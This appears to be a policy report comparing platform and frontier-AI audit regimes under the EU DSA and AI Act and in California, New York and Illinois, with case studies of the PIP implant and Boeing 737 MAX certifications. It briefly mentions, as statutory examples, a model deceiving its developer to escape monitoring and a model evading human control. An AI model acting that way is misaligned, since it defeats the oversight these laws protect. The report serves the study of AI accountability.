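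In the Temu case, an independent testing body bought products from the site on behalf of regulators, including chargers that failed basic tests (PPC Land's *EU hits Temu with EUR200M DSA fine over illegal product risk failures* (2026)). Temu's 2024 risk assessment had relied on general information about online shopping, and the Commission concluded that it seriously underestimated how likely customers were to find illegal goods. An auditor who checked only whether Temu had a documented procedure might have missed that underestimate.

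The Commission can also require changes after a fine. In October it accepted a plan under which Temu will assess its own platform, measure whether its safeguards work and examine whether its recommender system promotes illegal goods (The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026)). Temu has four months to produce an interim assessment. In November the Commission preliminarily found that Temu had failed to reduce the risk, which is a separate breach from failing to assess it.

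AliExpress called its fine disproportionate and said the Commission had not given enough weight to the company's improvements (Corder (2026), in *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*). The company had until 20 October to submit its own plan.

Some companies have settled. TikTok promised a better public archive of advertisements, and Meta made commitments in November 2026 about how users report illegal content and appeal moderation decisions. Meta's commitments did not end the separate case over fraudulent advertisements.

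### Company-paid audits as a public record

Critics object that a platform defines its own risks and benchmarks, then pays the firm that checks them. Even an honest auditor has a commercial reason to avoid being replaced. X's change of auditor is the best evidence for the criticism. X rejected an unfavourable audit, and its next auditor withheld judgement on the same questions.

The main reply is that the yearly reports create a record for regulators and researchers. The case against Meta supports this. In the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), investigators noted that the risk of fraudulent advertisements had remained largely unchanged across Meta's first four risk assessments. They took this pattern, which a single assessment could not have shown, as a sign that Meta had not learned from experience.

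Using these reports as evidence could encourage companies to write less in them. The Temu decision reduces this incentive, because the Commission treated a vague assessment as a breach in itself.

Audits have added less to enforcement so far, but they have revealed some of the platforms' private benchmarks. Facebook, for instance, interpreted its duty to handle complaints in a "timely" way as handling them within 72 hours. It considered users frequent offenders after seven violations in a year, and then blocked them for 24 hours. Holznagel thought this surprisingly lenient, a criticism outsiders could not have made without the audit report.

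Researchers have also used the risk assessments to compare platforms over time. Liberties and EPD, two European civil society groups, examined whether companies attributed risks to the design of their services or only to users who misuse them, and whether anyone could measure the effect of the safeguards. Readers cannot tell from the published reports whether users are safer, because companies choose most of the figures. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but Scott and Jahangir could not tell what share of all AI-generated videos this was.

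Data access under Article 40 could help outsiders check these claims, but the audits are a poor guide to whether it works. No auditor gave a negative opinion on this duty in the second round, but that same winter the Commission fined X, partly for obstructing researchers. KPMG attributes some of the uncertainty to limited testing and open investigations.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the first AI chatbot to come under these rules. OpenAI had until the end of November to comply, according to *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company must now assess and reduce systemic risks, commission yearly audits, give researchers data and publish reports.

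The designation rests on ChatGPT's ability to search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that it had 159.1 million search users in the EU, who account for only part of its use. OpenAI will clearly have to consider what happens when ChatGPT searches the web to answer a request for election news. It is less clear how far the DSA's duties cover a conversation about suicide in which ChatGPT never searches, although American states are suing OpenAI over conversations about suicide.

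The public will also have to wait for the results, because OpenAI does not have to publish its first risk assessment until it has received its first audit, probably in late 2027.

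## State laws and the EU code for frontier AI developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable AI models, and the EU regulates such models under its AI Act. These rules apply to companies based on the models they train, regardless of how customers use them. Under the state laws, the largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, which several had already promised to do voluntarily. Illinois will also require an outside auditor to check every year whether developers followed their frameworks.

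### How a safety framework becomes binding

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, despite the Trump administration's opposition to state AI laws. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), SB 315 closely follows the definitions and structure of the other two laws.

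All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their main duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The laws would not normally cover the bank or the software firm in the hiring example, even if the hiring program ran on a frontier model.

A large developer must do four things:

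- Write a framework explaining how it identifies dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it makes sure that staff follow these rules.
- Publish the framework and comply with it.
- Publish a report with each new model, including a summary of its risk assessments and of any part outside evaluators played in them.
- Report critical safety incidents to the state. In Illinois, these include losing control of a model in a way that causes injury or death. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

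The table draws on a comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), another law firm's guide.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for the framework and audit |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
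| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In all three states, the deadline shrinks to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger to life.

These laws make it much easier to punish a developer for breaking a promise. Suppose a developer's framework promises that outside biologists will test every new model before release, and the developer releases one without the tests. Under consumer protection law, the FTC would have to show that the promise misled customers about something important to them. The Illinois attorney general will only have to show that the developer did not follow its framework.

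Developers still write their own standards. Illinois lists ten subjects that a framework must cover but sets no maximum level of risk for any of them, so a cautious company and a reckless one could both comply.

### When a developer rewrites its framework

A large developer in Illinois must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. California has the same rule. The developer does not need the state's approval, and the Illinois act gives officials no power to block a change they consider poorly justified.

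Suppose the biologists' tests would take six weeks and a competitor is about to release a similar model. If the developer skips the tests, it breaks its framework and risks a fine, but if it first deletes the promise to run them, it can release the model and explain the change up to 30 days later. Until then, the public may still be reading the abandoned promise, although the developer is not allowed to make misleading statements about its compliance.

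These rules allow a developer to make changes like Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its general commitment to pause. There is good reason to allow them, since a law that froze the early capability thresholds would have preserved their mistakes. The duty to publish also has some value, since outsiders learned in 2025 that Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from its website only because a monitoring group noticed.

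### Illinois's yearly audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the first in the United States to require frontier developers to commission independent audits. The table lists its terms.

| Point | Rule |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers of frontier models with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates |
| Required act | Hire an independent auditor every year, from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later |
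| Standard | Section 10 of the act, which includes the duty to follow the framework |
| Access to evidence | Everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents |
| Checker | A third party with demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety |
| Consequence | A civil penalty, capped at $1 million the first time and $3 million for each later violation |

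The Illinois act bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor and can replace it after a critical report, as X did under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). The Illinois act does not limit how many years an auditor can stay. It also does not define "financial interest", so, unlike the DSA, it may let a firm audit a developer that recently paid it large consulting fees.

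Developers can restrict note-taking, forbid copying and make auditors read documents on company premises. Some of these restrictions are sensible, because a leaked description of a model's security could help someone steal the model. But an auditor who cannot keep copies will find it harder to defend a finding that the developer disputes.

The auditor's report must list the people involved, their conflicts of interest, the method and the kind of information they reviewed. It does not have to disclose how the developer selected the auditor or how much the developer paid the auditor.

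Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted copy, but the audit rule does not entitle them to the full report. Another part of the act exempts any unredacted reports they hold from freedom of information requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some.

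Only the attorney general can enforce these penalties, and must sue and prove a violation, such as failing to follow the framework, commission the audit or report an incident. A bad audit therefore does not automatically lead to a fine. The maximum first penalty is $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million and 0.01 per cent for one with $10 billion. The larger company could earn much more than that by releasing a model a month earlier. A public lawsuit over safety might cost it more in lost customers than the fine would.

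Finding auditors may also be difficult. Latham & Watkins expects few to be available at first, because accounting firms may lack technical knowledge, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence from developers. Many assessment organisations are so small that they could come to depend on the AI companies that pay them, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*.

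Lawyers are already preparing developers for the audits. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest a trial audit before the first compulsory one. The law firm Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and advises companies to review the role of legal privilege. After the Workday ruling, a developer might have its lawyers run the trial audit and keep the results secret. It could then fix any problems, or rewrite its framework so that they no longer counted as violations.

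Employees may reveal problems that an audit misses. The act prohibits developers from punishing staff who work on critical safety risks for reporting violations of the act to the state. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

### What the auditor certifies

Under the statute, the auditor examines compliance with "this Section", meaning Section 10, which covers the framework, the reports on new models, summaries of risks from the company's internal use of its models, and the ban on misleading statements. The duties to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and register with the state are in other sections, so the audit is narrower than the check on the whole act that several law firms describe. An auditor may look at how the company responds to incidents, because the framework must cover that, but does not have to certify that the company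 reported each one to the state within 72 hours.

The lead auditor signs to certify the audit's results, including whether the developer "substantially complied", but does not certify that any model is safe. Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards for a model that answers more than 60 per cent of questions correctly on a biological weapons test. A new model scores 58 per cent, and the developer releases it without the extra safeguards. The auditor can confirm that the developer followed its rule without deciding whether 60 per cent was a sensible limit or whether the test measures danger.

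Two parts of the audit could go further. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real power. Nobody was responsible for judging this under the White House commitments. The auditor must also consider the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that called its model harmless based on one poor test might break that ban, though the act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

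In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a different kind of review, in which an outside evaluator would examine the company's most capable models, judge the risks for itself and publish any disagreement with the company's main claims. Such an evaluator could object to the 60 per cent limit itself. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on auditors, quotes the proposal at length.

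### Rules for auditors in California and a study in Virginia

California has written rules for AI auditors but does not require frontier developers to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. As enacted, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organisations". The agency must consider auditors' expertise, methods and independence, and create procedures for suspending them. Its working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

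No company has to use one of these organisations. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of the system against a recognised standard will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with California's AI rules without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which also limits conflicts of interest:

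- Auditors may not assess a system that they materially helped to design or operate.
- They may not seek a job with the company during the audit.
- Someone who worked for the company on the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before joining an audit team.

An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. Without that rule, an auditor may avoid harsh findings in the hope of a job offer soon afterwards.

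The report must state what the auditor did not assess and where evidence or access was missing. A rule like this would have helped readers of New York's bias audits. Anyone can report misconduct by an auditor, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Complaints against licensed accountants go to the state accountancy board. Unlike the public oversight boards in company accounting, the agency does not have to inspect auditors' work routinely.

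The register will probably not cover the Illinois audits, because it is for audits of compliance with California law. Illinois requires audits but does not license auditors, while California will register auditors before it has a general requirement that frontier developers hire them. That may change soon. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

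Virginia has gone less far. As introduced, HB 797 would have let a state agency license verification organisations, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's *HB797* (2026). The enacted version, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), only orders a legislative commission to study the feasibility and cost of such a system. The study had a budget of $25,000 and a deadline of 1 November 2026.

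### The proposal to protect certified developers from liability

SB 813 began as a much more ambitious bill, under which California's attorney general would have authorised private organisations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. The bill's successive versions appear in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

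The presumption would have given developers a strong reason to submit to outside checks without requiring them to. It could also have encouraged certifiers to set detailed standards and update them faster than legislators can.

The objection is that a bad certificate would hurt the injured person, who would have to show that the developer was careless even though the developer and the certifier held most of the evidence. Because the certificate was worth money in court, developers would also have had a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, and certifiers would have had a reason to be lenient. Colorado's abandoned defence at least required a company to find and correct its violation.

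By January 2026 legislators had removed the presumption and proposed a state commission to oversee the verifiers. The commission would have set minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for companies that wanted to exceed them. Tech trade associations opposed the later bill too, while AI safety groups supported it. Legislators dropped the commission before passing the bill.

### The EU's code of practice

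The EU published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. But the AI Act binds developers whether or not they sign the code. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk" must evaluate those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

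Signing the EU code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies. A company that refuses to sign must show the European Commission's AI Office that its own methods are adequate, and can expect more questions.

Signatories to the EU code write a safety framework, as developers do under the American state laws, but they must also give the AI Office an unredacted copy, notify it of updates, and send it a report on each model's risks. A developer that weakened its framework would therefore have to explain the change to a regulator that can compare it with the AI Act's requirements. The code also requires independent outside evaluation in some cases. A company can avoid this if, for example, the new model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or if the company cannot find a qualified evaluator.

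Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model itself, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

By early December 2026, the Office does not appear to have fined any developer under these powers. It had held them for only four months, which is too short a time to judge its enforcement, since the Commission took two years to fine X under the DSA.

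### How much an audit can establish

Audits can range from a week of reading company documents to continuous monitoring by experts with access to the models, so a proposal for frontier auditing from early 2026 defines four assurance levels. At the first, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the second, they get more access and rely less on the company's statements. The third and fourth move towards continuous verification, and an audit at the fourth level should withstand a company's attempts to deceive the auditors. Under the proposal, the first level is a baseline for the industry and the second is a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

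Illinois does not require auditors to state their level of assurance, which would tell readers how far to trust a favourable report. A shallow audit and a thorough one could therefore both end with the finding that a developer "substantially complied".

More access does not solve every problem. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that useful assessment needs tests that measure what the assessors intend, which are notoriously hard to build. Assessors also need to know how people will use or misuse a system, and to agree on which risks matter most. The Center considers present knowledge inadequate on all three, and adds that good assessment depends on careful regulatory design.

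Developers and regulators may want different things from outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, describes some third-party work as extra expertise or capacity for a company's own testing. That work can improve a model, but it doesn't check the developer's claims.

### Social effects outside the definition of catastrophe

The Illinois framework and audit concern "catastrophic risk", which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. California and New York use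 essentially the same definition, according to Latham & Watkins.

The EU's concept of systemic risk is broader and includes large-scale harm to fundamental rights and society. But the code specifies only four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess, and it leaves each company to identify any others.

| Possible effect | American state laws | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Help with making a biological weapon | Covered above the thresholds for harm | Always assessed |
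| A cyberattack by an AI system acting alone | Covered above the thresholds for harm | Always assessed |
| Manipulation of people on a large scale | Generally left out | Always assessed |
| Discrimination in hiring or lending | Left out | Assessed if the developer identifies it as a systemic risk |
| Emotional dependence on a chatbot, or encouragement of self-harm | Left out | Assessed if the developer identifies it as a systemic risk |

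The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up gradually. Sixty deaths following sixty conversations with a chatbot would probably not count, even if the same fault in the model contributed to all of them. A hiring program that wrongly rejected a million people would not count either, because lost wages are neither injury nor property damage.

Supporters of the narrow focus argue that the worst harms call for the strictest rules. In June 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared frontier AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are essential but can kill many people if badly designed. He wanted compulsory outside testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could speed up the other three, and he wanted the power to block models that failed. A short list of risks also gives auditors a more manageable task than an open-ended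 study of society.

There is also a practical argument for leaving some harms out of the frontier laws. Before anyone uses its model, a developer can test whether the model helps people build a weapon, but it may not know how a bank's recruiters will use a hiring program built on the model. Discrimination and consumer protection laws already apply to some of the omitted harms.

This argument is much weaker for chatbots that developers offer directly to the public. OpenAI runs ChatGPT and has the records of how people use it, so it is better placed than anyone else to study dependence or self-harm. The frontier auditing proposal would have auditors examine such effects too. Illinois left them out of its audit and barred its cities from regulating frontier models, so Chicago could not easily require audits to cover them.

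## Delegated certification of medical devices and aircraft

Under Illinois's law on frontier AI, a private auditor will check whether a developer followed its own safety rules. Regulators of medical devices and aircraft have delegated similar work for decades. In Europe, the certification company TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of a manufacturer that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. In the United States, Boeing employees did much of the certification work for the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people in total.

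### What TÜV Rheinland certified

More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), according to FDAnews' *French court overturns ruling in implant suit*. EU law required PIP to have a notified body approve its implants before sale but let PIP choose the body, and it chose TÜV Rheinland.

In 1997, TÜV first certified PIP's quality system, its written procedures for designing, making and inspecting implants. In 2004, after the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also certified the implants' design. The design file listed NuSil, a brand of medical silicone gel, as the filling. TÜV's auditors returned about once a year to check that PIP was following the approved procedures.

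TÜV Rheinland's certification work for PIP did not involve opening an implant. In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), the company maintains that its job was to verify procedures, not to test finished products.

### How PIP deceived the auditors

PIP began using an unapproved gel in October 2002. Its employees hid the gel when they learned of an upcoming audit, and the company deleted its purchases of the gel from its database. TÜV made this easier by announcing its visits. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) records eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all of them announced.

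PIP did not falsify its records of approved gel purchases, however. These purchases fell sharply from 2002, and in 2004 the company bought none, although it made about 20,000 silicone implants that year. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, discussed this discrepancy in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023). TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department, so they could have compared gel purchases with implant production. They could also have asked NuSil how much gel it had delivered.

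TÜV argued that the comparison was much harder than it sounds. PIP bought many materials for several kinds of implant, and an auditor would have had to allow for old stock and cancelled orders. TÜV also said it had no duty to make the comparison unless it had reason to be suspicious.

### How the fraud came to light

The French health products agency, Afssaps, inspected PIP in June 2001, before the fraud began, and did not return until 2010. For most of that time it had between five and nine inspectors for almost all medical devices, while France had nearly two million such devices on the market. Afssaps' *Situation update on checking procedures performed by the health authorities* (2012) explains that TÜV sent its audit reports to PIP and did not have to send them to the agency automatically.

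In July 2008 a surgeon in Marseille reported to Afssaps that an implant had ruptured after eight months, and he sent the agency 12 more reports by the end of 2009. He also wrote to the agency in November 2008 and October 2009 about the quality of the implants. It replied in March 2010.

The rupture statistics had not looked alarming. By the end of 2009, doctors had reported ruptures in 0.11 per cent of the PIP silicone implants sold in France, which was within the range for other brands. Adding PIP's own reports raised the figure to 0.61 per cent, but the agency discounted the increase because it thought PIP reported more thoroughly than its competitors. By then doctors had also seen another 85 ruptures, enough to more than double their total, but they reported these only after the scandal broke.

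In November 2009 an expert forwarded photographs of containers of a different raw material, one labelled with PIP's name and town. The photographs, the surgeon's warnings and the rising number of ruptures led Afssaps to inspect the factory in March 2010. It found the unapproved gel there and suspended sales that month.

Afssaps doubted that an unannounced visit would have uncovered such a well-organised fraud. The French courts later concluded that it would have, because employees hid the gel only when they expected auditors. The courts' view is more convincing, because the judges had evidence from the criminal investigation and Afssaps had some reason to defend its nine-year absence.

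Tests showed that the gel was irritating and inconsistent in quality, but did not show that it damaged genes. France's cancer institute found no higher risk of the two cancers it examined. As a precaution, the government still advised surgeons to offer to remove the implants.

### The certifier's legal duties

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her PIP implants removed in 2012, sued TÜV for €40,000. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But they had to stay alert, and to take all necessary steps when evidence suggested that a device might break the rules. The court's press release, *The Court of Justice delivers its judgment in the case* (2017), adds that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but that national law determines when patients can claim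 damages. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim.

French courts disagreed with one another for a decade. The table is based on the Cour de cassation's ruling and on statements from the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021), as reported by Le Quotidien du Médecin, and the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021).

| Date | Court | Decision on TÜV |
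|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Toulon commercial court | Liable |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Not at fault |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | Overturned the 2015 decision |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Liable; 13,456 women could claim and 6,205 could not |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | Liable, but only from September 2006 to April 2010 |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Breached its duties, but a court in Lyon must reconsider the damages |

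Women who could claim under the February 2021 decision were each to receive a provisional €3,000 for anxiety. The Cour de cassation quashed part of that decision because it made TÜV pay for implants sold since April 2001, which was before the fraud began. In a companion ruling, *Pourvoi n° Z 22-11.541* (2023), the court also rejected the view that TÜV's duty to make unannounced visits began only in September 2006, because the missing gel purchases of 2004 should already have prompted one.

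Some women have won larger sums. In February 2023 the Aix court ordered TÜV to pay 13 women an average of €16,555 (Reuters, *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims*, 2023). The Cour de cassation confirmed twice in 2024 that the certifier could be liable (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, 2025).

TÜV stresses that the criminal courts recognised it as a victim of PIP's fraud. But a certifier can be both deceived and careless, and outside checkers exist partly to detect deception. Liability gives certifiers a financial reason to check more carefully, but the courts were still considering damages more than a decade after PIP's implants left the market.

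### Stricter device rules and their cost

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, made some of these optional checks compulsory. Notified bodies must visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples against the approved design. Experts from the Commission and other member states help assess a notified body before its own government can authorise it, and authorities regularly reassess its work. For the riskiest implants, an independent panel can examine the notified body's review of the clinical evidence.

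These rules demanded more work from fewer approved organisations. In a 2019 note, *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies*, the law firm Jones Day already described a "major bottleneck" and warned that wider surveillance duties would worsen it. The regulation was due to apply in May 2020, but the EU postponed it for a year because of the pandemic.

According to the Commission, by October 2022 notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the new rules and issued 1,990 certificates. More than 17,000 certificates under the old rules were due to expire in the first five months of 2024. Hospitals could have lost useful devices because notified bodies didn't have time to reassess them. In 2023 the EU therefore extended the deadline for many older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk, if their manufacturers applied for new certificates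 in time and did not significantly change the design.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the regulation. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, a July 2026 press release from the association of Germany's TÜV companies, warned that the proposal would largely abolish unannounced audits. The association fears that inspectors would often find defects only after someone became suspicious or suffered harm. Notified bodies earn money from audits and also complained that the proposal threatened their finances. Still, the PIP case supports the association's argument, because if surprise visits are allowed only after a warning sign, someone has to notice the sign first.

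### How Boeing employees certified the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers appoint employees to check designs on its behalf. The manufacturer pays these employees, but they must apply the FAA's rules. Boeing had about 1,500 of them, and the FAA office that oversaw the programme had just over 40 staff.

The FAA has practical reasons to delegate certification work to manufacturers. In 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told Congress that doing all the work itself would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Boeing's engineers also know their aircraft better than a small government office can. The US Transportation Department's inspector general (2020) reported that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing.

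The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which could push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Engineers made the software much more powerful during development.

| | Early design | Final design |
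|---|---|---|
| When it could act | At high speed | At high and low speed |
| What triggered it | A sensor measuring the wing's angle to the airflow, plus high g-force | The angle sensor alone |
| Maximum stabiliser movement each time | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

The aircraft had two angle sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly.

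The inspector general found that Boeing had told the FAA that MCAS was a modification of an existing system and would rarely activate. The FAA's flight test staff learned about the later changes to MCAS, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided what training pilots needed told investigators that they had not. In March 2016 Boeing asked those training officials if it could leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed.

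The House Transportation Committee's report *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes the commercial pressure behind these decisions. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing staff worried that calling MCAS a new function could mean more certification work and training. They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to the existing system, and a Boeing employee authorised to represent the FAA agreed.

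Delegation therefore weakened the FAA's check, because the agency handed over most of the detailed review and some of the people doing it had reasons to protect their employer's schedule. In a 2016 Boeing survey quoted by the committee, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who responded said they perceived undue pressure.

### The four-second assumption

In their safety assessment, Boeing's engineers assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognise the problem and start to correct it within about four seconds. They therefore classified such a failure in normal flight as "major" rather than "catastrophic".

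That classification determined how safe the equipment had to be. Under FAA guidance, a major failure can be allowed to occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a catastrophic one must be rarer than once in a billion hours, and no single fault may cause it. If Boeing had classified the failure as catastrophic, it could not have let MCAS depend on one sensor.

Suppose a fleet flies a million hours a year and has ten such failures, the most the guidance allows for a major failure. Nobody dies if every crew responds correctly, but if one crew in 100 does not, the fleet will have a fatal crash about once every ten years. A small error in an assumption about how crews respond can therefore make a carefully engineered aircraft unsafe.

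In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, examined Boeing's simulator tests with pilots. Boeing had moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but had not simulated the failed sensor. In the accidents, false sensor readings also made the control column shake and set off speed and altitude warnings, so the crews had to work out what was happening amid several alarms. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers account for the effect of all these alerts on pilots.

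Boeing had evidence that pilots might take longer than the assumed four seconds to respond. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and described the result as catastrophic. According to the House committee, at least four of Boeing's authorised employees knew about this test, but none told the FAA.

Other mistakes contributed to the accidents. Indonesian investigators found that the sensor on the Lion Air aircraft that crashed in October 2018 had been miscalibrated during repair, and they criticised the maintenance and the pilots' communication with each other. The NTSB complained that Ethiopia's report on the second crash, in March 2019, did not adequately cover the crew's performance. A safety assessment should allow for such mistakes, because ordinary crews and maintenance staff make them.

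Testing MCAS as software could have confirmed that it did what its designers intended. Certification lacked a socio-technical evaluation in which airline pilots who had never heard of MCAS faced the full set of alarms.

### Changes to Boeing's powers

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Act requires the FAA to approve each employee who acts for it at large manufacturers, and managers who interfere with these employees' work can be penalised. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that move flight controls without the pilot's input. The FAA cannot delegate decisions on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour, which addresses the problem with MCAS.

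A final airworthiness certificate confirms that a finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue these certificates for new 737 MAXs in 2019 and for new 787s in 2022. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue some of them again, with the company and the agency alternating weeks.

The conflict of interest remained under the new rules. An expert group required by the 2020 act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its authorised employees to protect them better, but could still retaliate against them through pay decisions or layoffs. In January 2024, a fuselage panel had blown off a 737 MAX in flight because Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the bolts that held the panel in place. The NTSB blamed Boeing's inadequate training and oversight of factory workers, and found that the FAA's weak supervision had contributed.

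Boeing also faced a criminal case. In January 2021 it admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines. A jury later acquitted the only employee prosecutors charged. In November 2025 a judge dismissed the case against the company at the Justice Department's request, but criticised the deal behind it.

### What supports aviation besides certification

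Commercial flying is very safe. In *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), Barnett and Reig Torra estimate that one passenger died for every 13.7 million boardings worldwide from 2018 to 2022, a period that includes both 737 MAX crashes, compared with one for every 350,000 from 1968 to 1977. Certification explains part of this improvement, but its effect is hard to separate from the effects of better engines, pilot training, air traffic control and other safeguards.

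One of these safeguards is incident reporting. American pilots, mechanics and controllers can report mistakes confidentially to a NASA system. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid an FAA penalty, though not for crimes or accidents. Because of this protection, the industry learns about dangerous situations before anyone is hurt. PIP's regulator, by contrast, depended on busy surgeons for reports, and its most persistent informant waited more than a year for an answer.

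Accident investigation adds evidence that the manufacturer does not control. Under international rules, investigators try to prevent future accidents rather than assign blame, and they can use flight recorders, wreckage and maintenance records. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond if a faulty sensor caused the nose to pitch down. Few AI systems leave such clear evidence of harm, so there may be nothing to investigate unless the law requires companies to keep records.

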